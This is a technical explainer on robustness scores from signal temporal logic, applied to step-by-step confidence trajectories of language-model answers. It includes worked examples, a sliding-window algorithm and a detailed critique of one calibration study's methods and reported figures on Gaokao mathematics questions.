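Strict and non-strict inequalities get the same score, so c > τ also scores c_t − τ. "And" takes the minimum because both parts must hold, and the one with less margin fails first. "Or" takes the maximum because one part is enough. "Always" is an "and" over steps, and "eventually" is an "or" over steps. For "until", each step t′ at which ψ might hold gets the lowest score among ψ at t′ and φ at every step before it, and "until" takes the highest of these scores.

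As before, the rules skip steps that do not exist. If an interval contains no steps, Fainekos and Pappas set the minimum to +∞ and the maximum to −∞. This matches the convention that "always" is true and "eventually" is false when there are no steps to check. The robustness of a whole trajectory is its robustness at step 1.

### The scores of the running example

The table applies the rules to c = (0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90), whose changes from step to step are +0.10, −0.30, +0.40 and +0.10.

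| Formula | Scores of the inner condition, step by step | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| ◇[0,4] (c > 0.8) | −0.20, −0.10, −0.40, 0.00, +0.10 | +0.10 (maximum) |
| □[0,4] (c ≥ 0.5) | +0.10, +0.20, −0.10, +0.30, +0.40 | −0.10 (minimum) |
| □[1,4] (Δ ≥ −0.2) | +0.30, −0.10, +0.60, +0.30 | −0.10 (minimum) |
| □[1,4] (−0.25 ≤ Δ ≤ 0.25) | +0.15, −0.05, −0.15, +0.15 | −0.15 (minimum) |
| ◇[0,3] □[0,1] (c ≥ 0.75) | −0.15, −0.35, −0.35, +0.05 | +0.05 (maximum) |

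The smoothness condition requires both Δ ≥ −0.25 and Δ ≤ 0.25, so its score at each step is min(Δ + 0.25, 0.25 − Δ), which equals 0.25 − |Δ|. In the last row, the inner condition's score is the minimum over two neighbouring steps. At step 4, for example, it is the smaller of 0.80 − 0.75 and 0.90 − 0.75.

When a formula has a single threshold on confidence, the score also shows how far the threshold could move without changing the verdict. Eventual confidence scores +0.10 with τ = 0.8, so it would remain true for any τ below 0.90. This is useful because the thresholds are usually no more than reasonable guesses.

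Robustness takes more steps to compute for an "until" formula. The table shows the computation for (c ≥ 0.35) U[0,4] (c > 0.8), which requires confidence to stay at or above 0.35 until it exceeds 0.8.

| t′ | Score of c > 0.8 at t′ | Lowest score of c ≥ 0.35 before t′ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | +∞ (no earlier step) | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.10 | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.40 | +0.25 | −0.40 |
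| 4 | 0.00 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| 5 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The robustness is the largest number in the last column, +0.05. It comes from the dip at step 3, where confidence is only 0.05 above the floor of 0.35.

### The sign guarantee

A formula is true if ρ is positive and false if ρ is negative. The proof starts with predicates and builds up to larger formulas. For a predicate, c_t − τ is positive exactly when c_t exceeds τ. Negation reverses both the sign and the truth value. For "and", ρ is the minimum over the parts. If the minimum is positive, every part is true, and if it is negative, at least one part is false, so the "and" is false. For "or", ρ is the maximum. If the maximum is positive, at least one part is true, so the "or" is true, and if it is negative, every part is false. "Always", "eventually" and "until" use only minima and maxima, so the same steps cover them.

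A score of zero doesn't show whether a formula is true or false. If the floor is raised to 0.4, as in the earlier "until" example, the formula above is still true but scores 0.00 because confidence dips exactly to 0.4. At step 4, c > 0.8 is false and c ≥ 0.8 is true, and both score zero. Donzé and Maler count zero as true. This is correct for c ≥ 0.8 but not for its negation, which is false at step 4 and also scores zero. Fainekos and Pappas's 2006 algorithm handles this better by computing the truth value alongside the score.

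Exact ties are rare when confidence is an average of token probabilities but common when a model outputs its confidence as a round percentage and the thresholds are also round numbers.

### The margin guarantee

The verdict cannot change as long as every value in the trajectory moves by less than |ρ|. Suppose no confidence value moves by more than e, where e is less than |ρ|. Then no predicate score c_t − τ moves by more than e. Negation preserves the size of a move. If every number in a list moves by at most e, its minimum and maximum also move by at most e. The robustness of the whole formula therefore moves by at most e, however many operators it contains, so it cannot reach zero. By the sign guarantee, the verdict stays the same.

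Fainekos and Pappas prove this for both true and false formulas. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler state it only for true formulas in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (2013), which is enough because the negation of a false formula is true and has the opposite score.

In the example, lowering every value by 0.09 would still leave confidence above 0.8 at step 5. The guarantee does not cover larger changes. Fainekos and Pappas distinguish the "robustness degree", the true distance to the nearest trajectory with a different verdict, from the "robustness estimate", the number the rules produce. The estimate can be smaller in magnitude than the degree, but never larger.

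How much smaller the score is depends on how one writes the formula. Take the trajectory (0.52, 0.20) and the property that confidence at some point falls below 0.5. Written as ◇ (c < 0.5), the property scores +0.30. It can also be written as (c ≥ 0.5) U (c < 0.5), since confidence must stay at or above 0.5 until the first time it is below. This formula is true of exactly the same trajectories but scores only +0.02, because the rule for "until" includes the margin by which 0.52 exceeds 0.5. Yet the verdict stays the same under any change smaller than 0.30, because if the first value drops below 0.5, the property simply becomes true one step sooner. Fainekos and Pappas give a similar example in their 2006 paper and call it a fundamental shortcoming of the rules.

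The estimate is exact for many confidence formulas. Suppose all the predicates are lower bounds on confidence, such as c ≥ 0.5 or c > 0.8, and the formula contains no negation. Lowering every confidence value by e then lowers every predicate score, and therefore the final score, by exactly e. A true formula becomes false as soon as e exceeds ρ, so the estimate equals the degree. This argument covers eventual confidence, "always above 0.5", two consecutive confident steps and the "until" formula in the table. Fainekos and Pappas prove the estimate exact in other cases too, including true formulas built only from predicates, "and" and "always".

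### Why properties of change need half the margin

Smoothness scores −0.15 in the example, but adjusting the confidence values by less than 0.15 can still make the trajectory smooth. Raising step 3 from 0.40 to 0.475 and lowering step 4 from 0.80 to 0.725 moves them by only 0.075 each. The changes between steps become +0.10, −0.225, +0.25 and +0.175, all within the bound of 0.25. The margin guarantee therefore should not be read as ruling out a fix that moves every confidence value by less than 0.15.

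The guarantee applies to the quantities that the predicates compare with zero, which Donzé and Maler call secondary signals. For eventual confidence, that quantity moves as far as the confidence does. For smoothness, it depends on Δ_t = c_t − c_(t−1), which can move by 2e if the two confidence values can each move by e in opposite directions. The verdict on a property of change is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only while every confidence value moves by less than |ρ| / 2. For example, the sharp drop from 0.70 to 0.40 scores −0.10, and moving the two values toward each other by 0.05 each brings the score to zero, where the verdict can change.

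Suppose that asking a model twice for its confidence gives values that differ by up to 0.08 at each step. In the example, the verdict on eventual confidence would stay the same, because its robustness is 0.10. The verdict on smoothness could change despite its robustness of 0.15, because smoothness depends on the difference between two confidence values, which can shift by up to 0.16.

One can also build the halving into the score. Fainekos and Pappas define a predicate's score as the distance from the current state to the boundary of the set where the predicate holds. If the state is the pair (c_(t−1), c_t), and distance is the larger of the changes in the two values, the jump from 0.40 to 0.80 is 0.075 away from being smooth, so its smoothness score is −0.075. The margin guarantee then applies directly to the confidence values.

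*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the halving happens automatically. The paper defines robustness for the first-order language of signals that Bakhirkin and colleagues introduced. In the example, a signal must stay within 0.5 of some constant level for eight time units. In the best stretch it ranges from 1.75 to 3.0, which is 0.25 more than the permitted range of 1.0. The score is −0.125, and moving the peak down and the low points up by 0.125 repairs the violation. The predicate compares each value with a level halfway between the extremes, rather than with another value of the signal.

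Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues compute their smoothness scores from differences in confidence, so readers have to divide those scores by two to get margins on confidence itself.

### Evaluating a formula from the leaves up

A formula forms a tree, with predicates as leaves and operators as branching points. To compute its robustness, a program scores each predicate at every step, then each operator whose parts already have scores, until it reaches the whole formula. The table shows these scores for a formula describing a dip below 0.5 followed within two steps by a recovery above 0.7.

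| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c < 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| c > 0.7 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| ◇[1,2] (c > 0.7) | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −∞ |
| c < 0.5 ∧ ◇[1,2] (c > 0.7) | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 | −∞ |

The outer ◇[0,4] takes the maximum of the last row, which is +0.10. The value at step 5 is −∞ because there is no later step in which confidence could recover.

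"Not", "and" and "or" take one operation per step. Temporal operators need more operations if computed naively, because a window of w steps needs w − 1 comparisons at every position, and most of those repeat comparisons made for the previous position. Donzé and colleagues avoid the repetition with a signal-processing algorithm that Lemire published in *Streaming Maximum-Minimum Filter Using No More than Three Comparisons per Element*.

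The algorithm keeps a queue of steps that could still supply the minimum of some window. When a new score arrives, the algorithm compares it with the score at the back of the queue. If the new score is lower or equal, it removes the older step, which is no longer needed because the new one is at least as low and stays in the window longer. It repeats this until the score at the back is lower than the new one or the queue is empty, then adds the new step at the back. It also removes the step at the front once the window has moved past it. The front of the queue always holds the current minimum.

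In the example, □[0,2] (c ≥ 0.5) requires c to be at least 0.5 for three steps in a row. The predicate scores are +0.10, +0.20, −0.10, +0.30 and +0.40. Each window covers three steps, so the program outputs the result for step 1 once it has read step 3.

| Step read | Removed | Steps in the queue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | none yet |
| 2 | none | 1, 2 | none yet |
| 3 | 2, then 1, from the back | 3 | −0.10 for step 1 |
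| 4 | none | 3, 4 | −0.10 for step 2 |
| 5 | none | 3, 4, 5 | −0.10 for step 3 |
| end of answer | 3, from the front | 4, 5 | +0.30 for step 4 |
| end of answer | 4, from the front | 5 | +0.40 for step 5 |

The trace takes five comparisons, while searching each window separately would take seven. For "eventually", a sliding maximum works the same way with the comparisons reversed.

The running time is proportional to the number of steps T and doesn't depend on the window width w. Each step enters the queue once and leaves it at most once. Every comparison either removes a step or ends the search for the current step. Each of these happens at most T times, so there are at most 2T comparisons. Lemire's version finds both the minimum and the maximum with at most three comparisons per value, compared with 2w − 2 for the naive method.

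"Until" needs one extra pass. For an "until" without a time limit, the program starts at the last step and works backwards with

u_t = max( ρ(ψ, t), min( ρ(φ, t), u_(t+1) ) ),

taking u_(T+1) to be −∞. In the example with a floor of 0.35, this gives 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 from step 5 back to step 1, in agreement with the earlier table. To add a limit of b steps, one takes the minimum of u_t and the score of ◇[0,b] ψ. Donzé and colleagues prove that splitting "until" in this way preserves the robustness as well as the truth value.

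They tested their implementation on random signals of 100,000 points. For ◇[1,2] it took 0.019 seconds, while a rival tool took 16.6 seconds. Widening the interval to [1,31] raised the rival's time to 27.3 seconds and hardly affected theirs. Their running time can grow exponentially with how deeply the formula is nested, because they treat signals as continuous lines and the intermediate scores can gain new corners at every level. A confidence trajectory has exactly T scores at every level, so the running time is proportional to T times the number of operators.

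Lemire found the naive method still viable for windows of fewer than ten values. The algorithm is worth using on signals with one value per token, or when a program must evaluate thousands of candidate formulas on thousands of answers.

### What minimum and maximum discard

One predicate score at one step determines the final robustness value, however long the trajectory is. In an invented example, a ten-step answer with confidence 0.90 at every step except one at 0.40 scores −0.10 on □ (c ≥ 0.5). An answer with confidence 0.40 at all ten steps gets the same score. Similarly, an answer that stays at 0.10 except for one step at 0.90 scores 0.10 on ◇ (c > 0.8), the same as an answer that stays at 0.90 throughout.

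Averages have the opposite weakness. In the earlier nine-step example, a single dip to 0.73 barely changes the mean. On □ (c ≥ 0.8), that answer scores −0.07, while a steady 0.952 scores +0.15. The minimum detects the dip but ignores how many dips there were. Which weakness is worse depends on whether one bad step is as strong a sign of a wrong answer as ten, and the definition of robustness cannot settle that.

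Joining formulas with "and" discards information in the same way. In the example, eventual confidence scores +0.10 and two consecutive steps at or above 0.75 score +0.05, so the joint score is +0.05, the lower of the two. If confidence at the last step were 1.00 instead of 0.90, eventual confidence would score +0.20, but the joint score would stay at +0.05. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues discard more by replacing every negative score with zero, so the example's −0.10 for a sharp drop and −0.15 for smoothness both become 0.

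Robustness also does not measure timing. Donzé and Maler draw three signals with the same positive score on an "eventually" formula. One is positive for much of the interval, another has a short spike, and the third becomes positive only just before the deadline, so a slight delay would make it fail. The running example is like the third signal, since only step 5 exceeds 0.8 and step 5 is the last one that [0,4] covers. If dividing the text differently added a step near the beginning, 0.90 would fall outside the interval and the score would drop from +0.10 to 0.00, although no confidence value had changed. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate "time robustness", which measures how far one can shift the times when predicates become true or false. By that measure, the example has no margin against a delay.

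Finally, scores of different formulas are not on the same scale. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot that must be past position 5 on a track of length 10 with more than 30% of its battery left. At position 6 with 80% charge, the two conditions score 1 and 50. The combined score is the minimum, 1, and it is the same for any charge from 31% to 100%, so battery level has no effect on it in that range. Chalupa and colleagues note that a minimum or maximum over quantities in different units has no direct physical meaning.

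Confidence has no units and always lies between 0 and 1, but the difficulty remains because the range of possible scores depends on the threshold. The score of ◇ (c > 0.8) can never exceed +0.2, while that of □ (c ≥ 0.5) can reach +0.5. One remedy is to divide each score by the largest magnitude that formula's score could have with the same sign. The example's −0.10 on □ (c ≥ 0.5) then becomes −0.20, and its −0.10 for a sharp drop becomes −0.125, because a drop could in principle violate its bound by 0.8. The −0.15 for smoothness becomes −0.20. The score for □ (c ≥ 0.5) now equals the smoothness score instead of the sharp-drop score.

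Choosing the range takes judgement. Averages of token probabilities cluster near 1, so a range taken from recorded answers would spread the scores out more than the theoretical range would, but it would change with the set of answers. Using one range for every part of a formula can also make a comfortable margin look small. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example in which a car must either stay below a speed of 50 or at some point exceed 2,700 engine revolutions per minute. The speed condition scores 45 out of a possible 50 and decides the result. Dividing 45 by 2,100, the engine condition's highest possible score, gives only 0.02.

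Instead of dividing the scores, *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies the hyperbolic tangent to every predicate score, which keeps the sign and limits the size to less than 1. This helps when raw scores differ by factors of a million, but it does little for confidence because the function barely changes numbers between −0.2 and 0.2. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) replaces the minimum with a weighted average that does not depend on scale.

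Mao, Venkat and colleagues leave the rules alone and convert the final score of each formula into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αρ + β))).

Their method fits α and β to labelled answers, which can put formulas with very different ranges on a comparable scale. With α = 20 and β = 0, a score of +0.10 becomes 0.88 and a score of −0.10 becomes 0.12. The conversion preserves the order of scores within a formula as long as α is positive, but with a nonzero β, a score of zero no longer converts to 0.5. With α = 20 and β = −1, a trajectory that satisfies the formula by 0.05 gets exactly 0.5, and one that satisfies it by less gets a lower value.

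## Scoring chain-of-thought answers with hand-written formulas

Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues used robustness, which is a margin, directly as the confidence in an answer. They computed the robustness of a confidence trajectory, replaced negative values with zero, and compared the result with whether the answer was right. They were concerned about tutoring, where a student who can't check a solution may trust a wrong one because it is fluent and confident.

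### Exam questions and three sources of confidence

The questions come from the Gaokao, China's national college entrance examination. Mao and colleagues used all 432 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the 2010 to 2022 exams collected in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models on GAOKAO Benchmark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). Zhang and colleagues consider it plausible that models have seen such questions in training. To make memorised answers less useful, Mao and colleagues rewrote every question twice, for a total of 1,296 items including the originals. They had OpenAI's o1 model paraphrase the wording, translated problems into another language such as French and back, and varied the symbols with templates.

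Each rewritten question keeps the original's answer key, which is correct only if the rewriting preserved the meaning. Mao and colleagues state that it did, but their illustration gives some reason for doubt. It replaces the same set expression with integers satisfying √x ≤ 4 in one version and integers satisfying x² ≤ 16 in another, but the first set runs from 0 to 16 and the second from −4 to 4. Three versions of a question also test much the same mathematics, so the 1,296 items provide less information than 1,296 separate questions would.

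The study uses only Qwen-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. Its developers also tested it on Gaokao questions in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). Mao and colleagues do not report how many questions the model got right. Zhang and colleagues tested other open models of six or seven billion parameters, which scored between 23% and 36% on the objective mathematics questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

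One of the printed problems gives the vectors a = (2, 3) and b = (x, 6) and asks whether x > −9 is a necessary or a sufficient condition for the angle between them to be acute. The dot product, 2x + 18, is positive exactly when x > −9. But at x = 4 the vectors point in the same direction and the angle is zero, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient. Qwen-7B incorrectly answered that it is both. Mao and colleagues show its solution as five steps with the confidence trajectory (0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The mistake is in the fifth step, which decides whether the condition is sufficient and has a confidence of 0.9.

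The paper uses three sources of confidence: token probabilities, the model's evaluation of itself, and an "internal" source. A diagram describes the internal source as an analysis of "logical consistency, multipath consistency or rewrite frequency", which does not involve the model's activations. The paper gives no formula for it, so other researchers could not reproduce those scores. For the whole answer to the vector problem, the diagram gives an internal confidence of 0.54, but a table gives 0.99. The diagram's numbers may be only illustrative.

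### The three scores

Once the negative values are gone, each formula reduces to simple arithmetic on the trajectory:

- eventually confident: max( 0, highest c − τ )
- stable or increasing: max( 0, ε + lowest Δ )
- locally smooth: max( 0, δ − largest |Δ| )

Δ is again the change from one step to the next, and the highest and lowest values are those within the formula's interval. Mao and colleagues chose τ, ε and δ by grid search, trying many combinations on held-out questions with known answers and keeping the best. They do not report the chosen values or the intervals. For illustration, the table uses τ = 0.7, ε = δ = 0.3 and intervals that cover the whole answer.

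| Trajectory | Eventually confident | Stable or increasing | Locally smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector problem, answered wrongly (0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Flat at 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Flat at 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The wrong answer to the vector problem gets the highest possible eventual-confidence score because one of its steps has a confidence of 1.0. The stability and smoothness formulas depend only on differences in confidence, so a perfectly flat trajectory gets the highest possible smoothness score whether the model's confidence was 0.95 or 0.30 throughout, and whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that repeats a mistaken idea with steady confidence scores better on both formulas than one that corrects a mistake.

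### Four rules for reshaping the trajectory

Before applying a formula, Mao and colleagues optionally reshape the trajectory by a fixed rule. They do this because a sudden rise in confidence after an uncertain step can be misleading, since the later steps build on the uncertain one. The reshaped value at step t is written c′_t.

Causal minimum smoothing lets confidence rise only a margin m above its lowest earlier value:

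c′_t = min( c_t, min over i < t of c_i + m ).

Exponential decay smoothing blends the current value with past ones, using a weight α between 0 and 1:

c′_t = α · c_t + (1 − α) · (1/t) · Σ_{i<t} c_i.

Monotonic penalty smoothing halves a rise that follows a step below a threshold θ:

c′_t = (c_(t−1) + c_t) / 2 if c_(t−1) < θ and c_t > c_(t−1), and c_t otherwise.

Guarded smoothing caps a rise from below θ at θ plus a tolerance e:

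c′_t = θ + e if c_(t−1) < θ and c_t > θ + e, and c_t otherwise.

The next table shows each rule's robustness on the running example before negative values are set to zero. The formulas use the same thresholds as before: 0.8 for eventual confidence, 0.2 for a sharp drop and 0.25 for smoothness.

| Rule | Reshaped trajectory | Eventually confident | Stable or increasing | Locally smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
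| None | 0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.80, 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Causal minimum, m = 0.1 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Exponential decay, α = 0.5 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.42, 0.61, 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Monotonic penalty, θ = 0.5 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Guarded, θ = 0.5, e = 0.05 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.40, 0.55, 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

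Causal minimum smoothing works against the formula for eventual confidence, which rewards an answer for reaching high confidence late, because smoothing keeps the values low after any uncertain step. After the dip to 0.40 at step 3, no later value can exceed 0.50, however sure the model becomes. The highest remaining value is 0.70, so the robustness falls from +0.10 to −0.10 and the score from 0.10 to 0. Each method is defensible on its own, but using both amounts to requiring an answer that was never in doubt.

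Monotonic penalty and guarded smoothing mostly delay the jump in confidence. They lower the value at step 4 but leave step 5 at 0.90, because the original value at step 4 was above the threshold. With guarded smoothing, confidence then rises by 0.35 from step 4 to step 5, almost as much as the 0.40 jump the smoothing was meant to reduce.

In exponential decay smoothing, Mao and colleagues describe the second term as the average of past values, but the formula divides the sum of the t − 1 past values by t. At step 1 there are no past values, so the formula multiplies the first value by α. With α = 0.5, a flat trajectory at 0.90 becomes (0.45, 0.68, 0.75, 0.79, 0.81), which rises although the model's confidence never changed. Despite the method's name, the weights on past values do not decay. Ordinary exponential smoothing blends each new value with the previous smoothed value, so old values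 gradually fade. *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (Mao and Venkat, 2026) later used that version.

Three of the rules can only lower confidence or leave it unchanged, and exponential decay smoothing lowers any flat trajectory. If a model is overconfident, lowering its confidence improves calibration, whether or not the trajectory's shape is related to correctness.

### Calibration error by source

Mao and colleagues averaged all results over three runs because the model's answers varied between runs. The table gives the ECE for each source. For the formulas and the reshaped average, it shows the ECE with the best reshaping option, which for the formulas could be no reshaping.

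| Method | Token probabilities | Self-evaluation | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence value per answer | 0.324 | 0.692 | 0.694 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.246 | 0.158 | 0.173 |
| Histogram binning | 0.139 | 0.095 | 0.185 |
| Average over steps | 0.141 | 0.542 | 0.603 |
| Average over steps, reshaped | 0.107 | 0.486 | 0.573 |
| Eventually confident | 0.174 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| Stable or increasing | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.056 |
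| Locally smooth | 0.122 | 0.076 | 0.083 |

Temperature scaling and histogram binning are standard corrections that also need labelled answers. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Histogram binning replaces each confidence value with the accuracy of its bin on the labelled data.

The formula "stable or increasing", with exponential decay smoothing and the internal source, has the lowest ECE in the study, 0.056. For that source and for self-evaluation, every formula does far better than averaging over steps. Mao and colleagues conclude that their approach "consistently improves calibration metrics".

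Token probabilities are an exception. Their lowest ECE, 0.107, comes from applying causal minimum smoothing and taking a plain average, without any formula. The best formula gets 0.114. That gap is meaningless, since the standard deviations between runs are 0.048 and 0.063. But the formulas need labelled data to set their thresholds, so they should beat a plain average, and they usually didn't here. Of the 15 combinations of a formula with a reshaping option, 13 have a higher ECE than the unreshaped average.

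The table also makes the formulas look slightly better than they are. It shows the best of five options for each formula, and Mao and colleagues likewise highlight the best results on the test questions. With 15 noisy combinations per source, the lowest figure will be partly luck. The standard deviations reflect only the randomness of the model's answers, not the uncertainty from using these 432 questions rather than others.

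Reshaping improved the average in all 12 cases, as expected if confidence was generally too high. Its effect on the formulas was less consistent. Causal minimum smoothing raised the ECE of eventual confidence for all three sources (0.174 to 0.250, 0.082 to 0.136 and 0.102 to 0.119). This is consistent with the conflict in the worked example, although the Brier scores for the same pairs fell slightly.

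### What the grid search adjusts

The definition of robustness does not guarantee that 20% of answers scoring 0.20 are right. The eventual confidence score is at most 1 − τ, and the smoothness score is at most δ. The "stable or increasing" score exceeds ε only if confidence rises at every step, and even then only slightly unless the answer has very few steps.

The thresholds therefore determine how high the forecasts are. In an invented set of ten answers, three are right and confidence peaks at 0.98 every time. With τ = 0.8, every answer scores 0.18 and ECE is 0.12. With τ = 0.68, every answer scores 0.30 and ECE is zero. If eight answers had been right, the best τ would have been 0.18. A search for the lowest ECE sets τ according to the model's accuracy, although τ is meant to define how high confidence must be to count as confident. At each of these thresholds, all ten answers get the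 same score, so the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the extreme version of this on an image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images, then used that number as the confidence for each of 40,000 others. On a scale from 0 to 100, ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18, compared with 2.59 for temperature scaling. The Brier score, computed over all the categories the classifier could choose, worsened from 22.73 to 27.51.

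The results of Mao and colleagues fit this explanation quite well. The formulas helped most where average confidence was furthest from accuracy, with ECEs of 0.542 and 0.603. They helped least with token probabilities, where the average was already within 0.141 of accuracy, leaving little to correct. The best combination also fits, because exponential decay smoothing removes most drops, and without drops the score for "stable or increasing" stays close to ε for nearly every answer.

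The formulas may still contribute something. An answer whose confidence drops sharply does get a lower score, and such answers may well be wrong more often. One could test this by subtracting a constant from the plain average, choosing that constant on the same labelled data, and comparing the result with the formulas. Mao and colleagues did not make this comparison. They applied histogram binning and temperature scaling only to the single confidence value per answer, not to the average over steps. Even so, histogram binning alone lowered the ECE for self-evaluation from 0.692 to 0.095, close to the best formula's 0.076, without using the trajectory.

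AUROC would also help, but Mao and colleagues do not report it for any method. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, raising every confidence value by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged, and so does lowering them all by τ, except where scores hit zero and become tied.

### Brier scores near those of a constant forecast

The Brier score is harder to improve with a constant, and Mao and colleagues report it. The table gives the lowest and highest values over all reshaping options.

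| Method | Token probabilities | Self-evaluation | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over steps | 0.218–0.225 | 0.442–0.498 | 0.530–0.564 |
| Formulas | 0.218–0.243 | 0.234–0.253 | 0.238–0.257 |

For self-evaluation and the internal source, the formulas cut the score roughly in half. But all 45 of their Brier scores lie between 0.218 and 0.257, close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. Eight are worse than 0.25, including the 0.253 for the combination with an ECE of 0.056. For token probabilities, the best formula only ties with the reshaped average, at 0.218.

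The formulas beat temperature scaling and histogram binning on this measure, though mostly because those two baselines do poorly, both scoring above 0.25 for every source. With enough labelled answers, histogram binning should never do much worse than a constant forecast of the overall accuracy, but it scored 0.284 on token probabilities. Either the labelled set was too small or something else went wrong.

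The formulas can also be compared with a constant forecast equal to the model's actual accuracy. The paper doesn't report that accuracy, but its tables give an upper bound if the model was overconfident in every bin. Averaging the internal confidence over steps gives an ECE of 0.603, which would then be the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Mean confidence cannot exceed 1, so accuracy would be at most 0.397, and the constant forecast would have a Brier score of at most 0.397 × 0.603 = 0.239. Of the 30 formula results for self-evaluation and the internal source, 23 have higher, and therefore worse, Brier scores than this.

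A rougher calculation gives a lower accuracy. If confidence was too high by about the same amount for every answer and was only weakly related to whether the answer was right, the Brier score is roughly a(1 − a) + ECE², where a is the accuracy. For the internal average, a(1 − a) = 0.564 − 0.603² = 0.200, so a is about 0.28. The other two sources give about 0.29, and both figures fall within the range that Zhang and colleagues found for models of this size. At an accuracy of 0.28, giving every answer a confidence of 0.28 would produce a Brier score of 0.20, which is better than every method in the study.

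However, the formula results are hard to reconcile with that accuracy. At that accuracy, scores with an ECE of 0.056 should have a Brier score not far above 0.20, but the table lists 0.253. Both figures could be right only if nearly all the miscalibration came from a few answers with scores far too high, which is implausible when the maximum score is so low. The figures would make more sense if nearly half the answers were right. Perhaps Mao and colleagues used different thresholds for the two tables, or tested the tuned methods on a different subset of answers from the averages. In the second case, the comparison between formulas and averages would be unfair. Reporting the accuracy for each method would settle the question.

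The problem with the ceiling is easier to see with a much better model. On Gaokao mathematics, Mao, Venkat and colleagues report an ECE of 0.150 and a Brier score of 0.177 for averaged token probabilities from Qwen3-8B. The same rough calculation gives an accuracy of about 0.81. For the score of eventual confidence to average 0.81, τ could be at most 0.19, and almost every answer meets the condition "confidence eventually exceeds 0.19".

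### Errors in the reported results

The paper's text reports a Brier score of 0.056 on the internal source for "stable or increasing" with exponential decay smoothing, and calls it the best for that source. The table of Brier scores lists 0.253 for this combination. Its ECE is 0.056, which was presumably copied from the wrong table. The lowest Brier score listed for that source is 0.238, for local smoothness with monotonic penalty smoothing.

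Another entry must be wrong. For eventual confidence with exponential decay smoothing on the internal source, the tables give an ECE of 0.500 and a Brier score of 0.241, but Gruber and Buettner's bound implies a Brier score of at least 0.25. The minimum rises to 0.41 when the ECE's standard deviation of 0.497 over three runs is included, because the Brier score must be at least as large as the average of the squared ECEs. The neighbouring ECEs for this formula and source are all between 0.096 and 0.119, so a single failed run may be responsible.

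Mao and colleagues also write that eventual confidence with guarded smoothing outperformed all other approaches, with ECEs of 0.077 on self-evaluation and 0.096 on the internal source. But in their table, local smoothness with exponential decay smoothing is slightly better on self-evaluation (0.076), and several combinations are better on the internal source. The ECEs of 0.485, 0.465 and 0.480 that appear under two sample questions describe only those two samples, one right and one wrong. For token probabilities, the mean confidence is 0.985 and the accuracy is 0.5, which gives the ECE of 0.485.

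These slips make small differences between individual entries in the ECE table unreliable, but they don't change the main pattern, which is that the formulas beat the averages by a wide margin for two of the three sources.

### Limits that the authors state

Mao and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that they tested only one model, and they suggest trying Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 or DeepSeek. Mao and Venkat have since supplied a comparison for token probabilities. Averaging over steps had an ECE of 0.140 with Qwen3-8B on Gaokao mathematics, almost the same as the 0.141 for Qwen-7B. They reduced the Qwen3-8B figure to 0.036 without a temporal formula, by weighting tokens by how strongly they relate to the previous step and then applying ordinary exponential smoothing.

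All the questions were high-school multiple-choice mathematics, so a program could mark each answer by comparing letters. A formal proof or an essay can't be marked this way, and some parts of it may be right while others are wrong. The method also assumes that reasoning follows a single sequence of steps. Some prompting methods have a model explore several branches and return to earlier ones. For these, the authors suggest computation tree logic, whose formulas can refer to some or all of the possible continuations.

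The scoring happens only after the model has finished, so it can't change the answer. But the authors would like a tutoring system to use the confidence signal while a student is working, for example to offer a hint or catch an error early. They wrote both the formulas and the reshaping rules by hand, based on what seemed desirable in a trajectory, and never tested whether trajectories of right answers satisfy the three formulas more often than those of wrong ones. Mao, Venkat and colleagues started from that question and searched labelled answers for formulas that separate right answers from wrong ones.

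## Learning the formulas from correct and incorrect answers

An STL mining program takes recorded signals and searches for a formula that describes them or tells two groups of them apart, whereas monitoring checks signals against a given formula. Engineers use mining on systems whose requirements nobody has written down. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) describes 15 procedures. Some take the formula's structure from the user and only fill in the numbers, while others also search for the structure.

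### Templates with free parameters

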